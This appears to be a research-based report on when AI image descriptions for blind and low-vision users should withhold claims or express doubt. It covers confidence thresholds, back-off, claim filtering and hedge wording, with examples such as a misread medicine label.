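# When AI Image Descriptions Should Decline or Express Doubt: Confidence Thresholds and Hedging for Blind and Low-Vision Users

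## How AI describes images for blind people, and why its errors are hard to catch

Blind and low-vision people get AI-written descriptions of images from phone apps such as Be My AI and Microsoft's Seeing AI, camera glasses, screen readers (programs that read a screen aloud) and general chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of these products now use a vision-language model, an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. These models usually describe clear photos correctly, but when one is wrong, the user often has no quick way to find out. Designers therefore have to decide in advance what the product should do when a description may be false.

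### What people use the descriptions for

Part of the need for AI descriptions comes from the web, where many authors never add alternative text, the written description of an image that a screen reader speaks. WebAIM (2025), an accessibility group that scans the home pages of the top million websites every year, found no alternative text on 18.5% of the images. Adding images with useless text, such as a file name or just the word "image", brought the share to nearly a third. Lancaster and Cutmore (2026) report in *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* that a year later that share was still above one in four, and the average home page had gone from 58.6 images to 66.6. Social media adds more than a billion images a day, according to Microsoft's *Image Accessibility* project page.

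People also need descriptions of their own surroundings. In *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (Gonzalez Penuela, Jung and colleagues, 2026), 20 experienced users each spent two weeks with an app that ran on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, and together made 551 diary entries. Two-thirds of the use was in homes. People most often wanted to identify an object, and next most often to have text read out. They also asked whether pomegranates looked ripe and which moving box held a pet shop delivery, and a Paralympic athlete on a treadmill asked whether the guide dog was still close by. Visually impaired people also named choosing an outfit as a use in *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (Karamolegkou, Nikandrou and colleagues, 2025), where 87% of 106 respondents used AI for visual help or would consider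 it.

Medicine labels are a particular concern. *It's trained by non-disabled people* (Garg, Morgan and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 86 blind and low-vision Americans who already used AI descriptions. For a food label, 69% would mostly or always rely on AI alone, without asking a sighted person. For a medicine label, 45% would, although several of the tools warn against it. The alternative may be no information at all, which can also cause harm. In the American Foundation for the Blind's *Access to Drug Labels Survey Report*, an older survey of about 100 people, respondents described illness, emergency room visits and hospital stays that resulted from labels they could not read. The foundation was asking people who had already had trouble, so the survey cannot show how common these harms are. They do explain why someone would use AI to read a medicine label despite the warning.

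### From lists of objects to paragraphs

Early software described images by listing the objects it recognised. The title of one study of what people with vision impairments want, *Person, Shoes, Tree. Is the Person Naked?*, illustrates how limited these descriptions were. Captioning models, which wrote sentences, were better but still unreliable. In an earlier diary study by Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues, only 32% of 316 descriptions from Microsoft's captioning models matched what a human would have said. With GPT-4o, 92% of the first descriptions contained nothing false. The later scale counted only false details and did not penalise descriptions for leaving things out, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks. Users' average satisfaction still rose from 2.76 to 4.13 out of 5.

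Vision-language models also write much longer answers than people do. *Long-Form Answers to Visual Questions from Blind and Low Vision People* (Huh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared answers to 600 questions that blind people had asked about their own photos. Crowdworkers' answers averaged 1.7 words, while those from GPT-4V, an early vision-language model, averaged 73. The longer answers include explanations, details of the surroundings and tips for taking a better photo, but each addition can also be wrong. In the diary study, GPT-4o did much worse when people asked for details beyond the first one-sentence description. It gave wholly or partly wrong answers to 22.2% of the 549 questions that could be answered from the photo. For questions about text or graphics, the figure was 34.6%, and the mistakes included wrong cooking times and confusion between 100 mg and 200 mg.

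### Inventing, misreading, leaving out

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) sorts the errors into three kinds. A model may describe something that isn't there, such as a family picture in an empty frame. It may misread something that is there, such as "6 mg" on a label as "8 mg". Or it may omit something important, such as the warning label in an otherwise accurate description of a medicine.

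Respondents to Garg and colleagues' survey complained most about omissions. On a frequency scale from 1 to 6, they rated accurate captions that lacked critical information at 3.82 and completely made-up captions at 2.66. One respondent who wanted to know the colour of a lipstick got every word on the packaging except the colour. But people can only report the errors they notice. Someone who asks for a colour can tell when it is missing, whereas a misread number sounds just like a correct one, so misreadings are probably more common than the survey suggests.

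### Why the user cannot simply look

A blind person who asks a chatbot about a photo can't check the answer by glancing at the photo, as a sighted person can, and has to rely on the description and any clues the situation provides. One respondent in Garg and colleagues' study became suspicious of a medicine only because the prescription was taking far too long to finish, and then called the pharmacy. Users can also check a description by touch, with a second app or by asking a sighted friend, but more than half of the study's respondents rarely or never had a person verify a product description.

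How plausible an answer sounds is a poor guide to whether it is correct. In a study by Huh and colleagues, blind evaluators found incorrect answers more plausible than sighted evaluators did. In *Understanding How Blind Users Handle Object Recognition Errors* (2024), blind participants tried a prototype recogniser on fizzy drinks, crisps and tinned food. Garg and colleagues report that participants caught only half of its mistakes, even after repeated attempts, possibly because the products were so similar in shape and size. Chen and colleagues note that blind people also tend to trust social media captions too much.

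The photo itself is the other half of the difficulty, since the person who took it cannot inspect it. Much of what researchers know about this problem comes from VizWiz, which began as a phone app. From May 2011, a blind person could use it to take a picture, record a spoken question and get an answer from people online, typically after nearly two minutes. Gurari, Li and colleagues turned the pictures and questions into a public collection, described in *VizWiz Grand Challenge* (2018). Over four years, 11,045 users had asked 72,205 questions and agreed to share 48,169 of them. The researchers had the recordings transcribed so that nobody could recognise a voice, and removed pictures that showed faces, addresses, financial papers, prescriptions or nudity. They kept 31,173 questions (a later version, described in *Grounding Answers for Visual Questions Asked by Visually Impaired People* (2022),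 has 32,842). They collected ten new answers to each question from crowdworkers, who could also mark a photo as unsuitable or a question as unanswerable, meaning that the image did not hold enough information to answer it. For 28.63% of the questions, at least half of the ten crowdworkers marked the photo as unsuitable or the question as unanswerable. One of the unanswerable questions was "What type of pills are these?"

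In *Assessing Image Quality Issues for Real-World Problems*, Chiu, Zhao and Gurari (2020) asked five crowdworkers to look for flaws in each of 39,181 photos from the same app. At least two of the five saw bad framing in 55.6% of the photos, blur in 41.0% and a need for rotation in 17.5%. In 14.8%, at least two could not recognise the content. In *Quality of images showing medication packaging from individuals with vision impairments*, Davis, Xie and Gurari (2020) examined 265 photos of medicine packages and, as Garg and colleagues report the result, found 46% legible. The VizWiz team had removed prescriptions, so that sample probably represents over-the-counter boxes better than prescription bottles, where a mistake is most dangerous. The photos were also taken with phones from the early 2010s. Cameras have improved since then, but two-thirds of those who answered the question in the 2025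 survey still called taking a good photo the hardest part of the process.

AI models make more mistakes when describing flawed photos. Garg and colleagues tested four models on 1,859 VizWiz photos of products, and counted a caption as correct only if it had the product, brand and variety right. The best model, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, was correct on 98.5% of clean photos and 74.9% of flawed ones, although people had been able to identify the products in all the flawed photos. One photo showed a blurred box of Mucinex, a cough medicine, turned on its side with half of the M outside the frame. All four models got it wrong. In another photo, the box had moved just far enough to show the whole M, and three of the four got it right. A blind photographer has no way to tell those two photos apart. Newer models have since replaced GPT-4.1, so the exact rates are out of date, but no model can read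 print that the camera did not capture.

### A medicine bottle

Suppose a woman finds a bottle in her bathroom cabinet, photographs it and asks an AI model what it is. The drug's name is in large, readable type, but a reflection runs across the strength, which is 6 mg, and a warning about alcohol is out of view on the side of the bottle. In an older test that Gonzalez Penuela and colleagues cite, apps read every word of flat print but only 13% of the words on curved surfaces such as pill bottles. The model writes a short description containing four claims, or statements that can be checked separately. Each claim is shown with a confidence score, a number the system assigns to its own output, which should be higher when the output is more likely to be right. The scores here are invented.

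| Claim | Correct? | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| It is a white plastic bottle with a blue cap | Yes | 0.99 |
| The drug's name | Yes | 0.94 |
| The label says 8 mg | No, 6 mg | 0.55 |
| The dose is one tablet a day | Yes | 0.81 |

The designer now picks a threshold, the score below which the system withholds or changes its output. At a threshold of 0.70, only the strength scores too low. The system might then abstain on that claim and tell her that it cannot read the strength. Abstention means giving no description or answer, or saying that none can be given, and it can cover one claim or the entire photo. The system might instead hedge, which means giving the description but marking it as possibly wrong, such as "the strength appears to be 8 mg". Huh and colleagues quote a real hedge, in which a model wrote that the colour of an object "suggests it might be a jar of pasta sauce".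 A hedge can also be a number, such as a stated 20% chance of error. A third option, back-off, replaces the doubtful statement with a vaguer one that is more likely to be right. Here, the system could say "a single-digit number of milligrams", which is true but not very helpful.

All this depends on scoring each claim separately. Chen and colleagues object to a single confidence score for a whole answer because a paragraph mixes correct and incorrect statements. With one score for the bottle, the system would have to keep or drop the drug's name and strength together. Longer descriptions make the problem worse. If each of twenty claims independently had a 98% chance of being right, the whole paragraph would be free of errors only about two times in three (0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67).

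No confidence threshold will catch the missing alcohol warning, because the system made no claim about it to score. It could help only by reporting that part of the label is out of view.

Two measures show what a threshold does over many photos:

- Coverage = answers given ÷ photos or questions received
- Error rate among answers = wrong answers ÷ answers given

Suppose 100 people each ask for the strength on a bottle. With no threshold, the system answers everyone and gets 20 wrong, so coverage is 100% and the error rate among answers is 20%. With a threshold, it answers 70 and gets 7 wrong, so coverage drops to 70% and the error rate to 10%. Of the 30 people who got no answer, 13 would have been given a wrong strength and 17 a correct one. Those 17 are cases of over-abstention, which means declining when a correct and useful answer was available. This example assumes that the confidence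 scores are related to accuracy. If they weren't, about 14 of the 70 answers would be wrong, and the error rate would still be 20% even though 30 people got no answer.

### Three policies and where they part

A designer can have the system withhold anything below the confidence threshold or use back-off, which is milder. The system can instead describe everything and flag what is uncertain. It can also help the user check a description, for instance by offering a second one to compare, advising on how to retake the photo or connecting the user to a sighted volunteer. Products can combine these approaches, but the argument for each depends on different facts.

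One question is what users do when a system withholds an answer. If the woman with the bottle hears that the strength is unreadable, she may ring a pharmacist, or she may take the tablet anyway, and withholding helps only if she rings. Another is whether confidence scores predict errors. Had the misread 8 mg scored 0.95, it would have passed the threshold and reached her without a hedge, so withholding and hedging would both have failed. A third is whether models decline when they should, given that more than a quarter of the VizWiz questions had no answer in the photo. The last is whether stated doubt changes what users believe. If "appears to be 8 mg" leaves her as sure as "8 mg" would have, the hedge protects only the designer. Checking the answer depends less on the scores, but it takes her more time and effort, and she has to suspect an error first.

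## The case for withholding descriptions the system is unsure of

A blind user cannot look at the photo and discount a wrong caption. In *Accessibility Research*, Schiller and Farivar (2017) describe their work on Facebook's automatic photo descriptions. They give the example of a small woman described as a child, which could embarrass a user who comments on the supposed child. Their interviews with blind users persuaded them that a wrong item in a description is often worse than a missing one. On this view, a system should describe only what it is probably right about.

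Silence is also easier to notice than an error, so someone who hears no description at least knows to ask a friend.

This does not settle what "probably" should mean, or how much the system should withhold when a description falls short of that standard. Products differ considerably on both.

### Facebook's list of safe words

The bluntest way to apply the rule is to limit what the system can ever mention. Facebook did this in 2016 when it launched automatic alt text, which gave screen reader users on its iPhone app a list of things that might be in a photo. The company judged software that wrote whole sentences too inaccurate. Its engineers instead chose about 100 concepts that were common in photos and that their recogniser detected reliably, such as pizza, beard, snow and tennis. They left out anything open to interpretation.

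Each concept had to reach a precision of at least 0.8, meaning, for example, that at least four in five photos labeled "dog" had to show a dog. Some concepts reached 0.99. With this minimum, the system found at least one concept in just over half of all photos and listed nothing for the rest.

A second filter worked photo by photo. In AccessWorld's *What Facebook Wants You to Know about Automatic Alternative Text*, project lead Shaomei Wu explains that the recogniser generated candidate tags and the system then filtered them by confidence.

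A floor of 0.8 is less cautious than it sounds because it applies to each concept separately. Facebook's sample description listed six: two people, smiling, sunglasses, sky, tree, outdoor. If each only just met the floor and the errors were independent, all six would be right about a quarter of the time (0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26). Concepts at 0.99 would do far better.

The team had also tried reading out a confidence level with each concept. According to Schiller and Farivar, participants found this ominous or robotic, and it made them believe the system less. So the team dropped the confidence levels, raised the threshold and kept only a general "Image may contain" at the start.

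Facebook then tested the feature in a field experiment, reported in *Automatic Alt-text* (2017). It randomly assigned 9,000 users of VoiceOver, Apple's screen reader, to have the feature or go without it for two weeks. In the survey that followed, 73% of those without it said it was extremely hard to tell what recent photos were about, against 42% of those with it. The experiment shows that a cautious description is better than none, but it didn't compare cautious descriptions with fuller, riskier ones. Users' suggestions were mostly for more information, with 29% wanting the system to read text in images and 26% wanting more detail about the people.

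Five years later, Facebook's *Using AI to Improve Photo Descriptions for People Who Are Blind* (2021) reported a list more than ten times as long, with over 1,200 concepts, including landmarks, activities and kinds of food. The company had stopped relying on hand-labelled photos and had trained its model on billions of public Instagram images and their hashtags. Facebook also reports that screen reader users "made it clear that accuracy is paramount", and that it therefore deliberately left out every concept the model could not identify reliably. The announcement gives neither the new precision floor nor the number of users consulted, so it is weak evidence of what blind people in general prefer. It does support the argument that withholding need not be permanent, since a better model can cover more photos at the same standard.

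### One score for a whole caption

A fixed list of words doesn't work for a system that writes sentences, because a sentence can combine correct words into a false statement. The system has to check each caption after writing it.

Google added a feature like this to Chrome in 2019, for web images that lack alternative text. Google's *Using AI to give people who are blind the "full picture"* describes several models working on the same image. Some look for text, others look for objects, and the most sophisticated one writes a sentence. If any of them indicates that the result may be inaccurate or misleading, Chrome gives a simpler answer or none. This rule is stricter than averaging the models' scores, because one doubtful model is enough to block the sentence. When Chrome withholds everything, the screen reader announces "No description available", as 9to5Google (2019) reported at the launch.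 Google had produced more than 10 million descriptions during testing, but its announcement does not give the number of images that got none.

Microsoft's researchers published much more about how such a score works and what it achieves. The captioner that Tran, He and colleagues (2016), in *Rich Image Captioning in the Wild*, built for Microsoft produced a caption in these steps:

1. A vision model detected objects and other visual concepts in the photo.
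2. A language model used them to write a number of candidate captions.
3. A third model compared each candidate with the photo, and the system kept the best match.
4. A separate recogniser looked for celebrities and landmarks to name.
5. A confidence model scored the winning caption between 0 and 1.

The confidence model was a logistic regression, a standard formula that adds up weighted inputs and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

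score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

The inputs (the x's) included numerical summaries of the photo and the caption, the caption's length, the probability of its wording under the language model, how many of the detected concepts it mentioned and how well it matched the photo. The researchers set the weights (the w's) and the constant b using about 2,500 captions that people had already graded. If a caption scored below 0.25, the system discarded it and backed off to a template instead of staying silent, using either "this image is about" with the top concept or "a picture of" with a recognised name.

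Three crowdworkers graded each caption in the evaluation. On 1,380 photos from Instagram, the grades came out as follows, with celebrity and landmark recognition switched off:

| Grade | Meaning | Mean confidence score | Share without threshold | Share with threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | All the important details | 0.59 | 15.1% | 23.3% |
| Good | Some important details, no errors | 0.51 | 16.4% | 24.6% |
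| Bad | Possibly misleading, or misses the point | 0.26 | 60.0% | 47.0% |
| Embarrassing | Totally wrong, or may upset someone | 0.20 | 8.4% | 5.1% |

Tran and colleagues counted descriptions with the top two grades as satisfactory, and the satisfactory share rose from 31.5% to 47.9%. It rose from 44.9% to 55.7% on a set of photographs from MIT, but only from 73.4% to 75.2% on COCO, a collection of everyday photos. The captioner had learned from COCO photos and already described them fairly well, so there were fewer poor descriptions for the threshold to filter out. This pattern supports withholding for blind users in particular, because their photos are often blurred or badly framed and look little like typical training photos.

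The scores partly tracked caption quality, since the mean for excellent captions was almost three times that for embarrassing ones. But scores for different grades overlapped a great deal. The standard deviation within each grade was about 0.2, and the mean for bad captions was 0.26, right at the threshold. If the scores in each grade followed a bell curve, about half of the bad captions would have passed, while the template would have replaced about one good caption in eight, losing its details. More than half of the Instagram captions were still bad or embarrassing after the filter.

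A bigger problem with the measure is that the judges could see the photos, and nobody asked a blind person whether the captions were useful. A caption counted as good if it had some of the important details and no errors, so a vague but correct template could pass. Half of the improvement was in the top grade, which is odd because a template names only one thing. Perhaps many of the Instagram photos did show only one thing, or the judges were lenient. Either way, the rise to 47.9% shows that the system made fewer false statements, but not whether a blind person learned more from "this image is about a bottle."

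Microsoft later let its customers choose the threshold. Its *Overview* of alternative text in Image Analysis, a captioning service for developers, generally advises accepting only captions that score at least 0.4 in version 3.2, but notes that the right level depends on the images and the use. In a separate note on the service, Microsoft says a photo-sharing app might be better off missing some tags than showing wrong ones, while an insurer processing claims might prefer to catch everything because a human reviewer could flag the mistakes. A blind person alone with a phone has no such reviewer, so her case is closer to the photo-sharing app's.

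### Holding back only the doubtful part

Withholding the whole caption was reasonable for ten-word captions, but small chances of error add up in a long description. If each of twenty independent claims is 95% likely to be right, instead of the 98% assumed earlier, the chance that all of them are right is only 36%. To raise that chance to 95%, each claim would have to be 99.7% likely to be right. A system that required this would withhold nearly every long description, including the nineteen claims in twenty that were true.

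Real errors are not fully independent. A blurred photo tends to make many claims unreliable at once, so the user loses little if the system declines to describe it. But if glare hides one number on a medicine bottle, the system needs a way to withhold that number and still describe the rest.

One way is to move to a broader category, such as "a bottle" in place of "shampoo". Deng, Krause and colleagues (2012), in *Hedging Your Bets*, worked out how to do this for software that names the main object in a photo (the "hedging" in the title is back-off, not doubtful wording). They arranged the possible names in a hierarchy, with specific ones at the bottom and "entity", which covers everything, at the top. The probability of a broad category is the sum of the probabilities of everything under it, so going up the hierarchy always makes the answer safer. It also makes the answer less informative.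 Deng and colleagues measured information in bits:

information = log₂(all specific categories) − log₂(specific categories the answer still allows)

The system then picks the answer with the highest value of (information + λ) × probability. The number λ sets how much being right matters compared with being specific, and the designer raises it until the system reaches the accuracy wanted. Here is an invented example, in which the system knows 1,024 specific categories and is looking at a bottle of shampoo:

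| Answer | Categories it allows | Probability | Information (bits) | Value at λ = 0 | Value at λ = 20 | Value at λ = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shampoo | 1 | 0.45 | 10 | 4.5 | 13.5 | 49.5 |
| A bottle of hair product | 4 | 0.80 | 8 | **6.4** | 22.4 | 86.4 |
| A bottle | 32 | 0.95 | 5 | 4.75 | **23.75** | 99.75 |
| An object | 1,024 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 20 | **100** |

With λ at zero, the system answers "a bottle of hair product". At 20 it answers "a bottle", and at 100 it answers "an object", which is certain to be correct but useless.

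In a 2012 test with 1,000 categories, an ordinary classifier that always gave a specific name was right 41.5% of the time. Deng and colleagues set their system to be right 90% of the time. It then gave a specific name for 28% of the photos, a broader category for 55%, and only the label "entity" for the remaining 17%. Recognition has improved greatly since then, so a current model would give specific names far more often at the same accuracy.

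The weak point is the measure of information, which counts how many categories an answer rules out and ignores what the user already knows. Someone holding a bottle in the shower can feel that it is a bottle. She wants to know whether it is shampoo or conditioner, and back-off removes that detail. Back-off is more useful for a photo in a message or on a website, where the user may not already know that it shows an animal or a building.

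The other way is to delete the doubtful claims. In *Towards Statistical Factuality Guarantee for Large Vision-Language Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2025) have the model write a full description, split it into separate claims, score each claim against the image, remove those that score below a threshold and join the rest. Their method differs from others in how it chooses the threshold. They used 400 images with descriptions in which GPT-4o had already marked each claim as true or false. For each image, they found the lowest threshold that would have removed every false claim. They then sorted the 400 thresholds from lowest to highest and, for a target of 90%, used the 361st. If new images come from the same source, at least 90% of the filtered descriptions should contain no false claim. A threshold set on clear stock photos would carry no such guarantee for blurred photos from a blind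 person's phone.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) reports the results of filtering out uncertain claims from descriptions by LLaVA-1.5, an early open model that made at least one error in 87.8% of its descriptions. The filter removed 95.3% of the false claims and reduced the share of descriptions with an error to about 10%. But it also deleted every claim in 57% of the descriptions, and an empty description counts as free of errors. Only 43 of every 100 descriptions had anything left in them, and about 10 of those 43 contained an error, a rate of about 23%.

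Better scores reduce the damage. Atabuzzaman and colleagues show the image to the same model again with each claim, ask whether the claim is true, and use the probability the model gives to "yes" as the score:

score = P(yes) ÷ (P(yes) + P(no))

With this score, the filter left 25% of LLaVA-1.5's descriptions empty, down from 57%, and the error rate among answers, calculated the same way as before, fell to about 12%. The filter still emptied 40% of the descriptions of scanned invoices, which is discouraging for anyone who wants help reading their post.

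A different problem appears with newer models such as Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model from 2025. The filter left none of its descriptions empty and caught 79% of the false claims, but only about 12% of the claims it deleted were false, so the user lost seven or eight true claims for every false one removed. The model makes fewer mistakes, and a filter that looks for rare mistakes with an imperfect score will mostly delete correct statements. Facebook's experience suggested that users lose less to withholding as models improve, because fewer photos fall below the standard. These results suggest that each deletion also becomes harder to justify, so designers should probably use a lower threshold for a better model.

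Designers can also allow some errors. Li and colleagues assigned 3 penalty points for describing an object that isn't there and 1 for most other mistakes, and let the designer choose how many points a description may have. Before filtering, three-quarters of the descriptions from another model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, had ten claims or more. Even with 3 points allowed, enough for one invented object, the typical description kept only four claims.

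### Refusals that explain themselves

Withholding a description tells the user very little. Google's help page *Get image descriptions on Chrome* says that the screen reader announces "No description available" if Google can't describe an image. The phrase gives no reason, so the user can't tell a photo too blurred to describe from a clear one that the models couldn't interpret. She also can't tell whether the image mattered.

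Defenders of withholding can reply that this is a fault in the message, not the policy. The system can explain why it is declining and suggest what to do next. For the medicine bottle, it could say that glare covers the strength and ask the woman to turn the bottle and take another photo. Bad framing was the most common photo flaw that Chiu and colleagues counted, and a photographer can often correct it once somebody points it out.

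The reply is a good one for photos the user took herself, but it has limits. A low confidence score doesn't show its cause, so the system needs a separate way to detect glare, blur or a label that runs out of the frame. If it gets the cause wrong, she may take more photos for nothing. A user browsing the web can't retake a stranger's photo. In that case, a refusal can at most distinguish "too blurred to describe" from "clear, but the software is unsure", so that the user knows whether a sighted friend could help.

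Explanation matters even more when the system removes individual claims. Suppose the filter deletes "8 mg" and reads out the drug's name, the colour of the bottle and the dose of one tablet a day. The description sounds complete, so the woman may assume that the label gives no strength, or not think about the strength at all. Silence then loses its advantage over an error, which is that she can notice it. A system that withholds part of a description therefore has to tell the user that something is missing.

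### What remains of these systems in 2026

Chrome's fallback is still in place. Google's help page now lists 16 languages for the feature, which began in English only, but does not repeat the 2019 rule for when the models are unsure. Facebook's automatic alt text is also still available, and the American Foundation for the Blind includes it in a guide to the site's accessibility features. The guide confirms that the feature exists, but not that Facebook still uses its 2021 precision rule.

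On 25 September 2028, Microsoft will shut down Image Analysis, the service it has used to write alternative text in PowerPoint, Word and the Edge browser. Microsoft will support existing customers until then and urges them to plan a move to an alternative.

Newer products are more conversational. Google's *New AI and accessibility updates across Android, Chrome and more* announced that users of TalkBack, Android's screen reader, could ask Gemini, the company's vision-language model, follow-up questions about an image. Someone who receives a photo of a friend's new guitar can ask about its make and colour. Because users may ask about anything, engineers cannot vet a list of safe concepts in advance. A designer who wants to withhold doubtful answers must either score each claim as it arises or rely on the model to decline by itself.

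## The case for describing everything and saying how sure the system is

A system that withholds a doubtful description makes a decision for the user, and the argument for hedging is that she is better placed to make it. She knows what is likely to be in her kitchen and whether she is just curious about a photo or about to act on it, while the system has only the photo. If it reads out its best guess and marks it as doubtful, she can weigh the guess against everything else she knows.

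Some blind people want more description even at the risk of errors. In *Understanding Blind People's Experiences with Computer-Generated Captions of Social Media Images*, MacLeod, Bennett and colleagues (2017) asked six blind Twitter users whether they would prefer more information that was sometimes wrong or less information that was reliable. A 24-year-old software developer had just learned how wrong some of the study's captions were, but he still said "I'd rather have more information that could be wrong", because he could decide for himself whether to trust it. Another participant was willing to accept less information so that she could retweet photos with more confidence.

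### What a doubtful guess is worth

Suppose a man photographs a spice jar with a smudged label. The system's scores (invented here) are 0.40 for paprika, 0.35 for chilli powder, 0.15 for cayenne and 0.10 for everything else. A system with a threshold of 0.70 would give him no answer. But he knows he owns no chilli powder or cayenne. If the system told him the scores, he could rule those out, which would leave paprika with 0.40 of the remaining 0.50 and make it at least 80% likely. He could also smell the jar to check.

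Users already have ways of coping with mistakes in AI descriptions. *Beyond Visual Perception* (2025) reports interviews with 14 people who used Be My AI. They drew on their memory of a place, on sounds and on their own judgement, or asked another person.

The other thing the user knows is what a mistake would cost. Say that acting on a correct description gains her G, acting on a wrong one costs her L, and the description has a probability p of being right. Acting on it pays off on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which is the same as:

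p > L ÷ (G + L)

If the gain from a correct guess equals the loss from a wrong one, any guess that is more than 50% likely to be right is worth acting on. If the loss is nine times the gain, the guess has to be more than 90% likely, and if the loss is a quarter of the gain, more than 20% is enough. Someone scrolling past a friend's holiday photo probably needs a threshold near 20%, but a minute later, when she wants to comment on it, she may need one near 90%. A designer who sets one threshold for everybody has to guess both the gain and the loss, and no single threshold would suit this user in both situations.

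All this assumes that people test a description against what they know, but sometimes they invent explanations to make the two fit, as participants in MacLeod and colleagues' interviews did when a wrong caption didn't match its tweet. The argument also assumes that the doubt reaches users in a form they can use, and designers have tried very different ways of conveying it.

### Six forms of hedge

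In the earlier medicine example, the system misread the strength on the bottle as 8 mg and gave that claim a score of 0.55. It could word its doubt in at least six ways:

| Form | How it might sound |
|---|---|
| Fixed prefix | Appears to say: 8 mg |
| Graded phrase | I'm not completely sure, but I think the strength is 8 mg |
| Percentage | There's a 45% chance I'm wrong, but I think the strength is 8 mg |
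| Doubt about a single claim | This is a white plastic bottle with a blue cap. The strength might be 8 mg |
| Doubt with a reason | The strength looks like 8 mg, but glare covers part of the number |
| Tone of voice | "8 mg", spoken slowly or hesitantly |

A system can combine several of these. The fixed prefix is the easiest to build because it needs no confidence score, and the makers of large products have mostly chosen it.

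### The same prefix on everything

For example, Facebook put "Image may contain" before its descriptions to convey uncertainty, because no human had written or checked them. Its engineers tried speaking the confidence levels, which Schiller and Farivar's participants disliked, and listing the concepts in order of confidence. After surveys, lab studies and trying the feature themselves, the engineers chose to list people first, then objects, then the scene.

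The descriptions still reflected the confidence scores only in the order of items within the group of objects. The system listed the object with the highest score first, so "car, tree" meant that the car had scored higher, but a listener would have no way of knowing that.

Browsers use similar prefixes. Google's example of a Chrome description is "Appears to be: Fruits and vegetables at the market". Edge followed in 2022 with two prefixes, "Appears to be…" for descriptions and "Appears to say…" for text found in an image (Microsoft, *Appears to say*, 2022). The second prefix is a small improvement because it tells users whether they are hearing the software's summary or its reading of printed words.

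A prefix works well for distinguishing machine-written descriptions from human ones. TechRadar told its readers that Chrome's "Appears to be a bicycle" means there is probably a picture of a bike, but that AI wrote the description and may have got it wrong. This is useful to know because a website's author, unlike the software, knows why the picture is on the page.

But a phrase that never changes doesn't help users tell good guesses from bad ones. If 80% of a browser's descriptions are right and all begin with "Appears to be", the user has reason to be 80% sure of each. She has no more reason to doubt a bad guess about a blurred photo than a good one about a clear photo. Chrome reduces the problem by withholding descriptions when its models have low confidence, so the prefix appears only on the rest. Microsoft's reasoning for Edge was closer to a policy of describing everything. The company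 admitted that quality would vary but argued that some description is often better than no context.

That argument holds only if the guesses are good enough to be worth hearing, and those tested in NVDA, a free screen reader for Windows, seem not to have been. Test versions of NVDA included AI descriptions generated on the user's own computer, but the model often invented things, especially when the image was not a photograph. In NVDA's *Add warnings to AI image descriptions*, a developer put "Could be" in front of every description and warned users not to rely on the feature in high-stakes situations, while noting that this did not address the underlying issue. Sean Budd of NV Access, the organisation behind NVDA, replied to a user's question in Çiçek's *Inquiry about on-device AI image description feature in 2026.1 Alpha* (2026) that the feature would still not be in the 2026.1 release.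 Testers had found the descriptions too poor, and the feature made the program lag.

### Turning a score into words

A graded hedge changes with the confidence score. CaptionBot, a Microsoft captioning tool from the 2010s, used phrases such as "I'm not really sure but I think it's…" and "I'm 98% sure that's…". MacLeod and colleagues built a more systematic version for an experiment with 100 blind and visually impaired people. They sorted scores from Microsoft's captioning service into four bands and wrote two phrases for each, a positive one about the caption being right and a negative one about it being wrong. The second column below, added for this report, shows how often captions in each band would be wrong if the scores were perfectly calibrated, so that, for example, captions scored 80% were right 80% of the time.

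| Score | Captions that would be wrong | Negative wording | Positive wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 25% | 75% or more | I have absolutely no idea, but my best guess is… | I'm only sort of confident |
| 26–60% | 40–74% | I'm not completely sure | I'm pretty sure |
| 61–85% | 15–39% | There's a small chance I could be wrong | I'm really confident |
| Above 85% | Under 15% | There's no way I'm wrong | I'm absolutely sure |

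One of their captions was "a cat sitting on a counter next to a window", with a score of 80%. That falls in the third band, so participants heard one of four versions, depending on the group they were in:

- "I'm really confident that's a cat…"
- "There's a small chance I could be wrong, but I think that's a cat…"
- "There's an 80% chance that's a cat…"
- "There's a 20% chance I'm wrong, but I think that's a cat…"

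The last two contain exactly the same information, and differ only in whether they draw attention to success or failure. (The negative versions did make participants somewhat more sceptical of captions that didn't fit the tweet.)

If the same caption had scored 60%, the positive version would have been "I'm pretty sure that's a cat", and at 25%, "I'm only sort of confident". At 86%, the system would have said in the negative version that there was no way it was wrong.

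These phrases would mislead people even if the scores were perfect. A caption with a score of 30% is wrong more than twice as often as it is right, yet the positive wording for it is "I'm pretty sure". In the bottom band, a caption about a person on a surfboard in a skate park scored only 5%, and the picture was actually the text of a poem. "I'm only sort of confident" is a very generous way to introduce such a guess. The negative wordings are better in the lower bands, but the top one expresses no doubt, although up to one caption in seven in that band could be wrong. The jumps between bands are also odd, since moving from 85% to 86% changes "a small chance I could be wrong" to "no way I'm wrong".

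A designer could fix much of this by choosing better phrases, such as "this is probably wrong, but" for anything below 50%. Each phrase would still cover a range of confidence levels, and the user couldn't tell where in that range a description fell. Percentages give her that detail and let her apply her own threshold, as the argument about stakes requires.

But listeners need to know what a percentage measures. The cat photo showed three cats staring rather menacingly at the camera, and the caption was true but incomplete because it left out the joke. A listener who hears "80%" can't tell whether the remaining 20% covers only false statements or also captions that miss the point. Percentages also sound precise even when the scores behind them are unreliable. The captioning service gave a 98% score to a caption describing a horse on a lush green field, when the photo showed an alligator on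 a golf course.

### Which part is doubtful, and why

Another caption in the experiment, "a table topped with plates of food and Donald Trump", had a score of 99%. The photo showed a dinner table laid with plates and cutlery, with a picture of Trump's head in the middle that someone seemed to have printed and cut out. The caption was right about the table, but most listeners would wrongly assume that Trump himself was there. A single score for the whole caption could not show that the mention of Trump was the strange part.

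The same thing happens with the medicine bottle, whose four claims had scores of 0.99, 0.94, 0.55 and 0.81. There are two obvious ways to turn these into one number:

- The average is 0.82, which in MacLeod and colleagues' bands becomes "I'm really confident".
- The chance that all four are right, if the errors are independent, is 0.99 × 0.94 × 0.55 × 0.81 ≈ 0.41. In the same bands, that becomes "I'm pretty sure" or, in the negative version, "I'm not completely sure".

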